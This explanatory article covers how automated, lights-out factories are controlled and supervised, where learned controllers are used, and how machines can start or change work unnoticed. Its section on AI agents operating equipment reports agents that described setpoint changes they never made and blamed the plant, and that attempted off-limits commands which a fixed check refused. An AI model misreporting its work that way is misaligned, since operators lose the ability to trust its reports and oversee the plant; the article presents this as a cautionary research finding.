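# AI-driven industrial robots and production that runs without human awareness

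## How an automated factory is controlled and supervised

An automated factory is a plant in which computers direct most of the machines. Some run for a shift, a night or a weekend with nobody on the floor, which manufacturers call lights-out production. The control software has mostly consisted of rules written by engineers, but some machines are now partly run by a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Together, unattended production and learned controllers raise the question of whether a factory can start, change or continue work without any responsible person knowing.

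Control and supervision of an automated factory depend largely on which computer gives a machine its instructions, which one reports back, and whose screen shows the report. This equipment is called operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that sense or control physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and invoices.

### One job, from the order to the screen

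Suppose a customer orders 400 aluminium brackets and the plant will make them overnight, in a cell with one milling machine and one robot. NIST, the US standards institute, describes almost the same cell in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). In NIST's example, a machine controller processes the part, and a robot controller handles the raw stock and the finished pieces.

The order first reaches the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which tracks orders and stock. It then goes to the manufacturing execution system (MES), which turns orders into jobs for machines and records what they made. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Overview* describes these steps using the terms of ISA-95, an industry standard for connecting business software to factory controls. A large order is first split into work requests. For example, a plant might package a million bottles in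 four lots of 250,000. Each work request is then split into job orders, typically the smallest items on the schedule. A job order specifies the quantity, the material lot, the equipment to use, any training the staff need and the procedure to follow. For the brackets, these might be 400 pieces, a particular batch of aluminium, cell 3 and milling procedure 12.

The MES also sequences jobs. In NIST's (1999) account of MES functions, the dispatch list changes in real time as events occur. So even in a conventional factory, software may choose the minute a job begins. The people responsible accepted the order and set the scheduling rules, possibly long before.

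The job order then goes down to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and switches its actuators (motors, valves, clamps) in a fixed, repeating cycle. When the PLC detects that the mill is empty and its door is open, it signals the robot controller to load a blank. The robot controller is the hardware and software that powers and steers the arm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) counts it as part of the robot in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). It runs two kinds of program, which a later draft, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), distinguishes. The task program holds the instructions for a particular job, and someone at the plant can write it. The control program determines what the robot is able to do, and only the manufacturer can modify it after installation.

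While the mill cuts, smaller control loops run within the job. In each loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target value (the set point), and an actuator makes the correction. If the clamp should hold at 60 bar and the sensor reads 57, the controller opens a valve slightly and checks the reading again. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes, and people may be unable to meet the timing reliably. In both lit and dark factories, therefore, people choose the set points and look at the results, but nobody follows every cycle of the fast loops.

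The results travel back up by two routes. One leads to the supervisory control system (SCADA), software that monitors the controllers and passes operators' commands to them. (NIST keeps the term for scattered equipment such as pipelines and calls the single-site version a distributed control system, but the supervisory work is much the same.) A SCADA system polls its controllers at intervals, for which NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. It stores the values, displays them to operators and raises an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range. A person first becomes involved here, when the night operator sees that 212 brackets are finished and the clamp is at 60 bar. The other route leads to the MES, which receives a job response, a report of the material, equipment and people that the job actually used.

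These reports arrive more slowly at higher levels of the system. According to OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, "real time" means within a few seconds of the event at the level of the MES, but daily or within a few hours of the end of a shift for business software. A manager who opens the ERP system may therefore see data from the previous day. Some machines have no such reporting route. NIST observes that where a PLC is the main controller of a small system, there is generally no central server or operator screen.

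Tamas and Murar (2018) demonstrate a small working version of the whole chain in *Smart CPS*. A user entered a number of light bulbs in the business software, and the order passed through a commercial MES to a conveyor, a two-armed robot of a type that can work beside people, and a transport vehicle. The purchased software did not cover everything, and connecting the robot and the conveyor to the MES took in-house design and programming. Such custom links matter for supervision because they pass up only the data their programmers thought to include.

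### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort these computers using the Purdue model, which has levels from 0 to 5. The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Example from the bracket job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | The pressure sensor on the clamp |
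| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the cell |
| 2 | Local supervision | The SCADA screen for the cell |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The MES |
| 4 | Business systems | The ERP system that holds the customer's order |
| 5 | Company-wide network | Head-office software that compares output between plants |

CISA describes levels 4 and 5 together, as enterprise and business networks, but the table follows the customary practice of separating them. The numbering also varies between sources. In the ISA-95 scheme that the OPC Foundation describes, sensors are at level 1, PLCs at level 2 and SCADA at level 3. Tamas and Murar put both PLCs and SCADA at level 2.

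NIST recommends firewalls that permit connections only between neighbouring levels of the ladder, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot reach a PLC at level 1 directly. This is good security, but each level then gets most of its information about the factory floor from the level below. If the clamp sensor sticks at 60 bar, the PLC, the SCADA system and the MES will all record the same wrong figure, and comparing their records will not reveal the error.

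### A separate path for safety

A robot arm can injure someone whether or not it is making parts correctly, so the cell has a second chain of control for safety. For example, a light curtain runs a row of beams across the opening of the cell. When a person breaks a beam, the curtain signals a safety controller, which brings the robot to a safe state (the condition a machine must reach when a hazard or fault appears), typically by a protective stop. The production PLC may receive a signal that the stop has happened, but it cannot override it. Engineers call this kind of protection a safety function, meaning one whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury.

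The separation between control and safety systems is clearest in chemical plants and refineries. According to NIST, their safety systems use sensors, logic and actuators to act when a reading crosses a set threshold. These systems are often independent, so a failure of the ordinary control system does not disable them. Designers used to keep the two systems physically separate, with no network connection between them. Some modern products let them communicate or combine them in one device, but the safety part must still meet the same safety standard.

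ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) treats controls and safety functions under separate headings. The safety functions include a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped robot from restarting before a reset. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a cell can protect people with fences, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. If it uses the robot's own functions, the control and safety logic may share a cabinet, but a fault in the production program must not be able to switch the protection off.

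The safety path reacts to people and to physical limits, so it is of limited help in showing anyone what the factory is doing. If nobody crosses the light curtain and the machines stay within their limits, the cell can mill 400 wrong brackets without triggering any safety device.

### Taught, sensor-corrected and learned control

Industrial robots do not need AI to run without a person. They have a manual mode for teaching and an automatic mode for production. ANSI, the American standards body, describes a key switch on the handheld control unit that selects between the two. Once someone switches it to automatic, a robot with no learned component can load brackets overnight. The three kinds of robot control below differ in what determines the robot's movements.

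The oldest kind of robot control replays taught positions. A programmer moves the arm to each point, by hand or with the control unit, and stores it. If the stored pick-up point is 400 mm along the tray, the robot will go there every time, even if the blanks have slid to 406 mm, and it will keep gripping them badly until someone notices. This method is crude, but anyone who can read the program can predict what the robot will do.

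A sensor-corrected robot adjusts its motion or force to readings from its surroundings, which ISO calls sensory control. If the stored position of a blank is 400 mm and a camera locates it at 406 mm, the controller adds 6 mm. An engineer wrote that rule and can add a limit, for instance that the robot stops and calls for help if the correction exceeds 20 mm. The pick-up point will then always lie between 380 and 420 mm, provided that the software and the arm work correctly. The engineer can establish this from the rule, without testing every tray.

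A learned controller may have no stored 400 mm and no written rule for the other 6 mm. CISA describes machine learning as software that learns from data to make predictions or decisions without explicit programming. For a robot, the data might be many recorded grasps. Training adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs resemble the successful grasps. In operation, the system takes in a camera image and outputs a movement command. Such a robot may be able to pick blanks out of a jumbled heap, for which nobody could teach every position. But nobody can tell from the numbers how it will handle a blank unlike those in the training data. CISA lists this opacity as an obstacle to diagnosing errors and to auditing. It also lists model drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions depart from those in the training data, as they may when a plant changes its process.

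One system can combine these categories. For example, a learned vision model can locate the blank while written rules move the arm, in which case the 20 mm limit still applies. Learned software can also run at other levels of the control system. CISA notes that some PLCs run small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies, and that models at higher levels predict when equipment will need maintenance. If a model only recommends maintenance, a person still decides what to do to the machine. CISA urges caution when a model acts on the controls directly, without a person in between, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

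### Four meanings of "unmonitored"

People call a factory unmonitored in at least four different situations. The bracket cell can illustrate all of them.

- Nobody is on site: the cell runs in a locked building while a technician follows it from home.
- Nobody is watching: the screen correctly shows the cell milling the wrong bracket, but the control room is empty.
- Someone is watching, but the information is wrong: the operator sees a steady 60 bar from a stuck sensor while the clamp is slipping.
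- Someone knows but cannot intervene in time: the technician sees the cutting tool break, and the robot has loaded the next blank before she can stop it.

Production is unattended when nobody is on site. It is unmonitored, in the strict sense, when no responsible person knows what is actually happening, either because nobody looks or because the information is wrong. A technician who watches a tool break knows what is happening but lacks control, and better displays would not solve that problem.

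Absence from the floor does not by itself imply any of the other three situations. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* describes people who oversee lights-out production remotely and receive alerts when they need to step in. Siemens sells software for such plants, so its account describes what the products allow and does not establish that buyers have someone monitoring production. Still, a remote technician with accurate data and a working stop command is better placed to notice a problem and intervene than a worker who stands beside the cell but is not watching it.

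Being on the factory floor also does not guarantee that a person knows what the machines are doing. Someone next to the mill can see the arm moving smoothly and not know which procedure the MES has loaded. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on an AI system can miss safety-related information when the system misses it, and this can happen as easily on the floor as at home.

A person beside the machine can hear the cutter chatter or see the clamp slip without relying on the sensor, the PLC or the SCADA system. A remote operator loses those direct observations and has mostly the data that those systems send. To catch a stuck pressure sensor from home, she would need a second source that does not depend on that sensor, such as a camera on the clamp.

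## How much production runs without people, and where learned controllers are used

Nobody appears to publish a count of factories that run without people on the floor. The evidence is a handful of plant visits and company statements, plus robot statistics compiled for other purposes. It shows fairly clearly that unattended production has existed for decades but mostly relies on conventional automation. The best-documented learned controller in a factory works with a person nearby.

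### What "dark factory" claims amount to

The oldest well-known case is FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, which opened its first fully automated line in 2001, according to the New Atlas article *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*. The article also cites CNN Money's report that by 2003, robots in a FANUC factory near Mount Fuji were building about 50 other robots a day and running unsupervised for up to a month. *Direct input and output system*, a paper based on an interview with the engineer Tetsuro Mori, concerns FANUC's system for 720 hours (30 days) of unattended manufacturing. That figure may describe what the system could do rather than a measured run.

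Mori created the equipment that moves material in and out, and this equipment largely determines how long a factory can run without people. A cell like the one that mills the brackets stops when it runs out of blanks or room for finished parts, however good its robot is. FANUC says that in its machining factories, an automated warehouse supplies the workpieces and robots load and unload them. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a sheet-metal building, in operation since 2000, where robots cut, bend, weld and paint the cabinets for robot controllers.

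"Unsupervised" in these reports probably means only that nobody was on the floor. FANUC continuously monitors and records the state of the moulding machines in its plastics factory over a network. Not every floor was empty, either. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a description of a FANUC floor as big as a football field, with perhaps four people on it.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, attracted similar claims when it opened a plant in Beijing's Changping district in July 2024. The plant has 11 production lines and makes folding phones around the clock. Xiaomi advertised one phone per second, but SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* points out that the stated output of 10 million phones a year is one every 3.15 seconds. If all 11 lines contribute equally, each finishes a phone about every 35 seconds.

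The staffing claims are also more modest on closer reading. New Atlas reported that the factory was 100% automated, with no humans working the lines, but it quotes Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, as claiming full automation only for the "key processes". SlashGear gives 81% automation across the whole production line. Lei's claim is compatible with that figure if the other 19% consists of steps that Xiaomi does not regard as key. People also still supervise and maintain the machines, and New Atlas describes a small number of them in the "war room".

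Xiaomi has also said that its production software diagnoses equipment problems, improves process flows and can "evolve by itself". This is more relevant to human awareness than the phone count, because software that revises a process can leave staff with an outdated idea of how their plant works. However, the statements New Atlas quotes do not specify which settings the software may change or whether someone must approve the changes. SlashGear lists the software's jobs as scheduling, machine vision, defect detection, logistics and maintenance alerts. Much of that is ordinary work for a manufacturing execution system (MES), with cameras added for inspection.

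In September 2026, *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting the dark factories"; 武 and 洪, 2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, described several more plants. At ten in the evening, its two reporters found almost nobody in a workshop of Shenyang Machine Tool. Driverless carts carried workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms gripped and clamped them. A manager told the reporters that each worker used to load machines by hand and look after one or two at most, and that efficiency has since risen by 50%. The company has converted three workshops. The reporters' most specific example of AI there is software that checks camera images for open flames and people smoking, which suggests that people still go in.

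The other example is an ore-processing plant owned by the steel group Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean around two large mills that grind the ore. Staff control the whole process from a centre 2 km away, so unattended production can still be monitored.

Xinhua also gives national totals for "smart factories", which Chinese authorities sort into grades: more than 56,000 basic, more than 9,000 advanced, more than 500 excellent and 15 leading. These totals are not counts of dark factories, because the article does not define the grades by staffing. It gives no separate total for plants that run without people. It also reports that more than 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers use AI, but this could include a company that uses AI only to detect smoking on camera.

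Product variety limits unattended production more than robot speed does, according to the trade overview *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026). A machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run overnight with a robot loader, automatic gauging and tool-wear monitoring. A change in the product mix or a single fixture that drifts out of tolerance can make this fail. Workshops with short runs also rarely recover the cost of the extra sensors, inspection equipment and integration work. Assembly's *Lights-Out Automation*, an older trade article, quotes a similar view that removing the last 30% of human operators is inherently expensive, so some manufacturers ran lights-out only on the third shift, which is hard on people.

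Maintenance is another obstacle, because an empty building needs early warning of breakdowns. Many plants have only what Singh calls digital shadows, which are dashboards that display sensor data but cannot act on the equipment. If a dashboard predicts a bearing failure overnight, a person still has to see the warning and respond. Singh adds that most efforts to use learned models to close the loop between sensor data and equipment are still pilots or narrow applications such as anomaly detection.

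Unattended production is concentrated where the work is most repetitive. Repetition makes the machines easier to predict, but it also means one wrong setting can affect every part made overnight.

### What the robot statistics count

The number of industrial robots is much better known. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories had 5 million robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, an increase of 11%. China installed 354,000 of these (59%), followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with 36,219. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

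These figures include robots regardless of the software that runs them, because the International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses ISO's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An arm meets this definition whether it replays taught positions or uses a learned controller. 武 and 洪 report that the Chinese manufacturer Siasun put nearly 100 spot-welding robots into service this spring on a car-body line of the carmaker Geely. Each would add one to the total, however it was controlled and whether or not a worker stood beside it.

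The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists robots that use AI to work independently as a growing trend. The headline robot count doesn't show how fast that group is growing, so the useful evidence on learned controllers comes from individual installations.

### A learned controller on a motor production line

The fullest account comes from Neuromeka, a South Korean robot company. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell at the company's factory in Pohang that inserts three power cables into an electric motor and solders them. All the authors work for Neuromeka, so the results lack independent confirmation, but the paper reports failures in unusual detail.

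Machines already did most of the work on this line, such as winding the coils and welding the stators, but a skilled worker inserted the cables by hand. The motors lie on a table in random positions, the cables bend, and the clearance between a cable tip and its hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. A robot that replays stored positions cannot adjust for this variation.

Neuromeka's design uses learning only for the steps that need it. A rule-based task scheduler chooses the next step and the hole to fill, and taught motions handle the predictable moves. Learned controllers use images from ordinary colour cameras to guide the gripper to a motor, lower each cable into its hole and bring the soldering iron to the joint. The robot keeps its tool at a fixed angle during insertion and soldering. If a force sensor under the motor detects that a cable has jammed, the robot pulls back by 2.5 to 4 mm and tries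 again.

People supplied the training data by steering the robot with a remote control. The engineers needed about 8 minutes of data for picking up motors, just under 20 for inserting cables and 4 for soldering, plus 9 minutes of images for a network that finds the holes. But development and installation took more than a year, and the team discarded several designs.

In the reported run, the cell made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, excluding three stops. A jam in the solder feeder caused one stop. The other two occurred because the operator had forgotten to load cables, which the system could not check for. Excluding pauses for people nearby, the robot averaged 159 seconds per motor, compared with about 141 for experienced workers, though its times varied less. It succeeded in 322 of 324 insert-and-solder operations (99.4%).

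That percentage is per operation. Both bad joints were on black cables, and each motor has only one, so they must have been on two different motors. This means 106 of the 108 motors, or about 98%, came out right the first time. An operator repaired each of the other two in about 47 seconds.

Both failures came from the signal that marks an insertion as complete. Along with each movement, the insertion controller outputs an estimated probability that the cable is fully in the hole. When the estimate passes 0.95, the scheduler ends the step and moves on. The network learned this estimate from the human demonstrations, with the last 0.4 seconds of each one labelled as success.

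In both cases the cable tip landed on the edge of the hole. The robot kept pushing, and the cable bent and then snapped in, which made the cable and the robot's hand vibrate. For an instant the cable was fully inserted, so the estimate passed the threshold and the scheduler stopped the controller. The cable then settled back into a partly inserted position. The cell carried on, and the cable came loose in later handling.

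This is a small but well-documented case of unmonitored production in the strict sense. The software mistook a momentary state for a lasting one, though no part had broken and no sensor had stuck. No person knew about the bad joint until the operator found it in a routine quality check. Before the run, the engineers had added demonstrations to correct the opposite mistake, in which the estimate missed a finished insertion.

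The operator was near enough to find the fault soon, because someone had to come to the cell every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors. The run averaged about 172 seconds per motor, so around five motors passed between visits, and a repeated error could spoil all five before anyone saw it. At the same pace, an unattended eight-hour night would include about 500 operations. Two failures are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate there would be about three bad joints during the night, and nobody would find them until morning.

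After the run, the team built a monitoring system with eight checks. Only one of them, the time limit on insertion, had been in use while the cell made the 108 motors.

| Problem | How the system detects it | Rate during the run | Detection rate in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong motor size | Outline of the motor in the image | 0% | 100% |
| Foreign object or upside-down motor | Model that interprets images and text | 0% | 98.3% |
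| Missing or wrong cable | Comparison with images of correct loading | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Faulty lighting | Average image brightness | 0% | 100% |
| Insertion ended too early | Success estimate must hold for 0.5 seconds | 0.6% | 100% |
| Insertion not possible | Time limit | 0.9% | 100% |
| Failed solder joint | Success estimate, after the clamp opens | 0% | 78% |
| Solder feeder error | Electrical signal from the feeder | 0.3% | 100% |

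Each detection rate comes from 60 trials that mixed normal conditions with faults the team staged. The half-second rule deals directly with the vibrating cable, since a cable that springs back will not keep the estimate high for that long. For the soldering check, the cell opens its clamp after soldering. If the estimate still indicates full insertion, the solder did not hold and the cable has dropped back into the hole. This check is weaker because it missed many of the staged faults. It also reuses the estimate behind the original failures, so one flaw in the network could affect both checks. Kim and colleagues conclude that periodic human inspection remains necessary.

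Neuromeka also used learning to protect people near the robot, which had no fence around it. A neural network processed laser-scanner data ten times a second. The system slowed the robot to 70% of normal speed when something came near the table and stopped it when something entered the work area. The team presents this as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and the robot's built-in collision stop remained in place as a backup.

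### A learned controller in a chemical plant

In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the materials company JSR announced that a learned controller had run part of a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. The controller adjusted valves in a distillation process that operators had previously adjusted by hand. It used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The business later became ENEOS Materials, and in 2023 Yokogawa announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after the trial. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but the period of learned control they report is longer than Neuromeka's afternoon of soldering.

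Kim and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for the motor line, letting the real robot learn by trial and error. It repeatedly damaged cable tips and the tip of the soldering iron, and people often had to intervene, so the team switched to human demonstrations.

### General-purpose robot models

Each of Neuromeka's learned controllers does a single job. Much current research aims to build robotic foundation models, which learn from large, varied sets of robot data and can then adapt to many tasks with little extra engineering. If these worked reliably, a factory could give a robot a new job by instruction or demonstration, and product variety would limit unattended production less.

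Kim and colleagues compared their controllers with one such model, π0.5, after training it further on their own data. It succeeded less often at cable insertion than either their controller or conventional programs that located the cable and the hole and calculated the movement by fixed rules. It could usually reach and touch a motor, but it often gripped it at the wrong angle, which spoils the later steps. Every method had the same small amount of data, so the general model might do better with more. A factory that can collect only 20 minutes of demonstrations would still be better off with the narrow controller.

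In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use. The criteria cover the models' abilities as well as factory needs such as safe operation, fast enough computation and affordable integration. A language model helped make the ratings under deliberately conservative rules, and the researchers checked the method against expert opinion. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. They tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly elsewhere, so none had the combination a production line requires.

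The conservative method probably lowers the scores somewhat, because a model may have abilities that its developers did not document. Two of the three authors work in factory automation at Siemens, which sells conventional control equipment but also has reason to want usable new models. Neither point makes it likely that the list includes an overlooked production-ready model. The assessment also ranks control methods, from fixed rules through sensor-corrected control, specialised control and foundation models to generalists, which could take on new tasks from instructions alone. Neuromeka's controllers, the ones with a production record, are specialised by these definitions, two levels below generalists.

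### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots attract more attention than their numbers in factories justify. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on the robotics federation's first count of humanoids. That is just over 1% of the number of ordinary industrial robots installed in factories that year. The count covers robots, with or without legs, that look human-like and work autonomously in places designed for people.

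Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 7,000 robots sold were not doing productive work. They had been bought by research institutions or by companies that use them to generate data for training AI models. Carmakers are among the main early users, and she described their projects as pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants.

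The Chinese battery maker CATL has begun to use humanoid robots on its production lines, according to SlashGear, which does not give their number or tasks. Boston Dynamics, which belongs to the carmaker Hyundai, has not yet deployed its Atlas humanoid on a large scale, according to the Romanian news report *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* (DCNews). A demonstration on a real production line is still a pilot if engineers attend the robot and ordinary production does not depend on it. In routine use, the robot would work regular shifts with a known failure rate, and the line would stop when the robot stopped. Neither report documents this for a humanoid.

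This could change quickly. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoids to ship in 2026, about thirteen times the number sold in 2025, and 1.2 million by 2030. But before humanoids work unattended night shifts, someone would have to show that they can run for hours without help and stop safely. Stopping safely is harder for a machine that may fall over when it loses power.

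## How machines can start or change work without anyone knowing

Most work in an automated factory starts without anyone pressing a button. In Neuromeka's motor cell, a scheduler chose each step, and in the bracket cell, the MES sets when each job starts. This is usually harmless because the people responsible know roughly what the software will do and soon find out what it did. Problems arise when a command arrives by a route they were not thinking about, or when the report they rely on is late, wrong or unread.

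### Schedules and automatic restart

Machines most commonly start or change work unnoticed by following a schedule that someone set earlier. Suppose the planner at the bracket plant releases three jobs on Friday afternoon and goes home. At two in the morning the cell runs out of aluminium for the brackets, so the MES moves down its dispatch list and the cell begins to make hinges. The planner authorised the hinges but doesn't know the cell is making them. A night operator could see the change on the SCADA screen within a minute if she knew brackets were due. If there is no night operator, the planner learns of it on Monday from the MES records.

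Machines also resume work by themselves after a pause. After a protective stop, someone has to reset the robot, so at least one person knows. An ordinary production pause may not require a reset. If the cell stopped because the air pressure was low, engineers may have programmed the PLC to resume work when the pressure returns. The stop and restart are logged, but people may not read the log until the job finishes late.

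People can easily misread such events. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a case at a Korean research institute, in a test plant that supplies very dry air to a chamber. The unit that dries the air stopped twice outside its schedule. Its automatic control had caused both stops without a command from anyone, although a fault was the obvious explanation. The plant's operators also learned from experience that this unit can run an abnormal cycle while a status flag reports normal operation. Someone relying only on the flag, as a remote operator might, would have had no reason to look further.

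### A cloud service that released old commands

On 15 August 2023, 3D printers made by the Chinese company Bambu Lab began printing without their owners' knowledge. Although these are desktop machines and no AI was involved, the case is useful because the company published an account of how genuine commands led to unwanted printing.

Bambu Lab's customers send print jobs from a program called Bambu Studio to the company's cloud service, which sends a start message to the printer. The service failed twice in one day, from 10:03 to 11:10 and from 12:11 to 12:23 UTC, according to the company's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023). The company's first guess was "job jamming", in which a printer finished a job, the cloud never received the confirmation, and the service sent the job again. Some confused customers had also sent jobs again by hand.

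Three days later, Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) gave a more specific cause. One of the two software clients that carried messages to the printers had lost its connection. The service should have reconnected it automatically, but instead reported a reconnection that had not happened, and print-start messages piled up undelivered. Bambu Studio made this worse by repeating print requests as soon as it reached the cloud, until there were more requests than the service could handle. When the service detected a second connection failure, it reconnected properly and delivered the whole backlog. Any idle printer that received a message started to print.

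The printers appeared to be repeating their last job, according to *Unintended Printathon* (2023), a report on the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo. Some completed a second copy. Others still had the previous object on the plate and tried to print on top of it, so the moving head struck the object, damaging some printers. Bambu Lab offered spare parts and help with repairs, replaced wasted filament (the plastic that the printers melt), and gave two extra spools to customers whose printers were damaged.

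Each start message was valid and was for a print that a customer had once wanted, but it came at the wrong time. A printer that only checks whether a command is genuine will not catch that. The company's staff would have had trouble noticing because their own service showed a working connection. An owner in the room would have noticed at once, but the outage happened in the early morning in the Americas, and an owner who was asleep would have found a second object or a broken printer hours later.

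Bambu Lab changed its servers to discard start messages that are too old, and planned a matching check in the printers. A time limit would not stop a duplicate that arrives within a minute, but a check of the plate might. Printers with a laser scanner were to check for a leftover object before every job and prompt the user to step in if they found one. Models without the scanner were to display a reminder and wait for the user to confirm that the plate was clear. The company also announced continuous temperature checks on the print head and plate, with automatic heater shut-off, and better support for printing over a local network without the cloud.

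Requiring a person to confirm every job before it starts is safe, but it prevents unattended production. Bambu Lab let owners turn off the plate check, which is on by default. Factories face the same trade-off, and a plant that wants to run all night will be inclined to choose automatic checks over confirmation prompts because nobody will be there to answer them.

### Remote maintenance, updates and intruders

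Many suppliers can connect to machines they have sold in order to diagnose faults and change settings. If a technician in another city lowers a mill's feed rate, people at the plant find out only if she tells someone, a colleague is watching the screen, or somebody later reads the access log. In a similar incident at Joo and Kim's test plant, a series of setpoint changes came from outside the server that runs its AI assistant. Joo and Kim later gave four language models the plant's data and asked them to diagnose what had happened. Even with the written record of the incident, the models earned on average only 55% of the available points, so a log can show that a value changed without making the reason clear.

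Software updates are harder to notice, because they can change a machine's behaviour without changing any job. The order still calls for milling procedure 12 and the MES still records it, but the controller now carries it out a little differently. Bambu Lab's own remedy was an update of this kind. The new firmware (the software inside the printer) would make a machine hold a job that it would previously have started. That change was an improvement, and the company announced it. If a supplier didn't announce an update, the plant might not find out until the first odd part turned up.

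Intruders can use the same connections, and the information operators see may then be false. Stuxnet, malicious software that became public in 2010, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran while the operators' displays showed normal operation. In the 2017 Triton case, intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant over the network.

### Learned software that moves setpoints

A learned optimiser adjusts the targets that other controllers follow. Yokogawa's controller at the chemical plant did similar work on valves. Suppose the bracket plant installs an optimiser to shorten the machining cycle, and it finds that a lower clamping pressure saves a fraction of a second. It lowers the set point from 60 bar to 59, then to 58 a week later. If the permitted range is 50 to 70 bar, the pressure can fall to 52 over eight weeks without raising an alarm.

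Every display in this example is correct. The operator sees the true clamp pressure, 55 bar, but she may not remember that it used to be 60 or know that the change matters. An engineer would notice the change by comparing the current settings with the original ones. Otherwise, a quality inspector will probably discover it after a bracket has slipped in the clamp. Model drift makes the problem worse. If the plant switches to a more slippery alloy, an optimiser trained on the old one may keep lowering the pressure because its data doesn't link low pressure to slipping.

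### AI agents that operate equipment

An AI agent is software that can take a series of actions towards a goal. Many recent agents run on a large language model. CISA places language models mostly in business networks, at Purdue levels 4 and 5, and lists agents among the tools for improving business processes, including those that involve both business and engineering.

A planning agent can change what machines make without controlling them directly. If it raises an order for brackets from 400 to 4,000, the manufacturing execution system will divide and dispatch the work as if a clerk had entered the number. The cell operator sees a normal job. The person most likely to notice is whoever next compares the schedule with the customer's order. That could happen the following morning or on the day of the invoice.

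Joo and Kim gave agents much more direct control of the equipment. In 14 live runs at the dry-air plant, they gave an agent a goal, such as raising the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, and let it change one setpoint. Every command had to pass fixed checks that the agent could not alter. The agents, which were general-purpose language models, brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of the runs.

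The layer also refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or how far they could move it, so the agents had to learn this from the refusals and were not quite disobeying. In 11 cases they tried to adjust the chilled water, which the plant's own instructions recommend adjusting together with the supply air. An agent that understands a plant will try to adjust everything connected to its goal, and without the layer the refused commands would have gone through.

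The agents' reports were more worrying than their commands. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, an agent based on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its messages during that time described five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice the agent found that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. In the GLM-5.2 runs, 24% to 68% of the agent's factual claims had no support in the data it had at the time. The share was 4% to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that checked the plant before every reply.

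Someone following that run through the agent's messages would have believed that the agent was steadily adjusting the temperature. The plant's server logged every setpoint about every 15 seconds, so anyone who checked the log could have seen the actual setpoints almost immediately. An AI agent's account of its own work, however fluent, is therefore a poor substitute for the equipment's log.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, notes that an AI agent's correct diagnosis can still lead to an action that exceeds the authority people have delegated. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds that corrective actions by such agents are rarely recorded in a form others can audit, or checked against the plant's interlocks and operating limits before execution.

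### AI agents that write control programs

Suppliers now sell agents that write the programs inside the PLC. Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent became generally available on 20 April 2026, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). It works with TIA Portal, the software in which engineers program Siemens controllers. Siemens says it piloted the agent with more than 100 companies in 19 countries, and that the agent completes tasks two to five times faster than manual work, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality".

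The range of tasks Siemens' engineering agent can do matters more here than its speed. The product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists writing and correcting PLC code, generating tests for it, changing properties of many program objects at once, setting up motor drives and networks, and programming how operator screens behave. The agent checks its own output and then presents it to an engineer for review. Siemens announced two further capabilities at the VivaTech fair in 2026, and Elektroniknet's *Siemens* (2026) describes the agent as moving from on-screen suggestions to action in the physical world.

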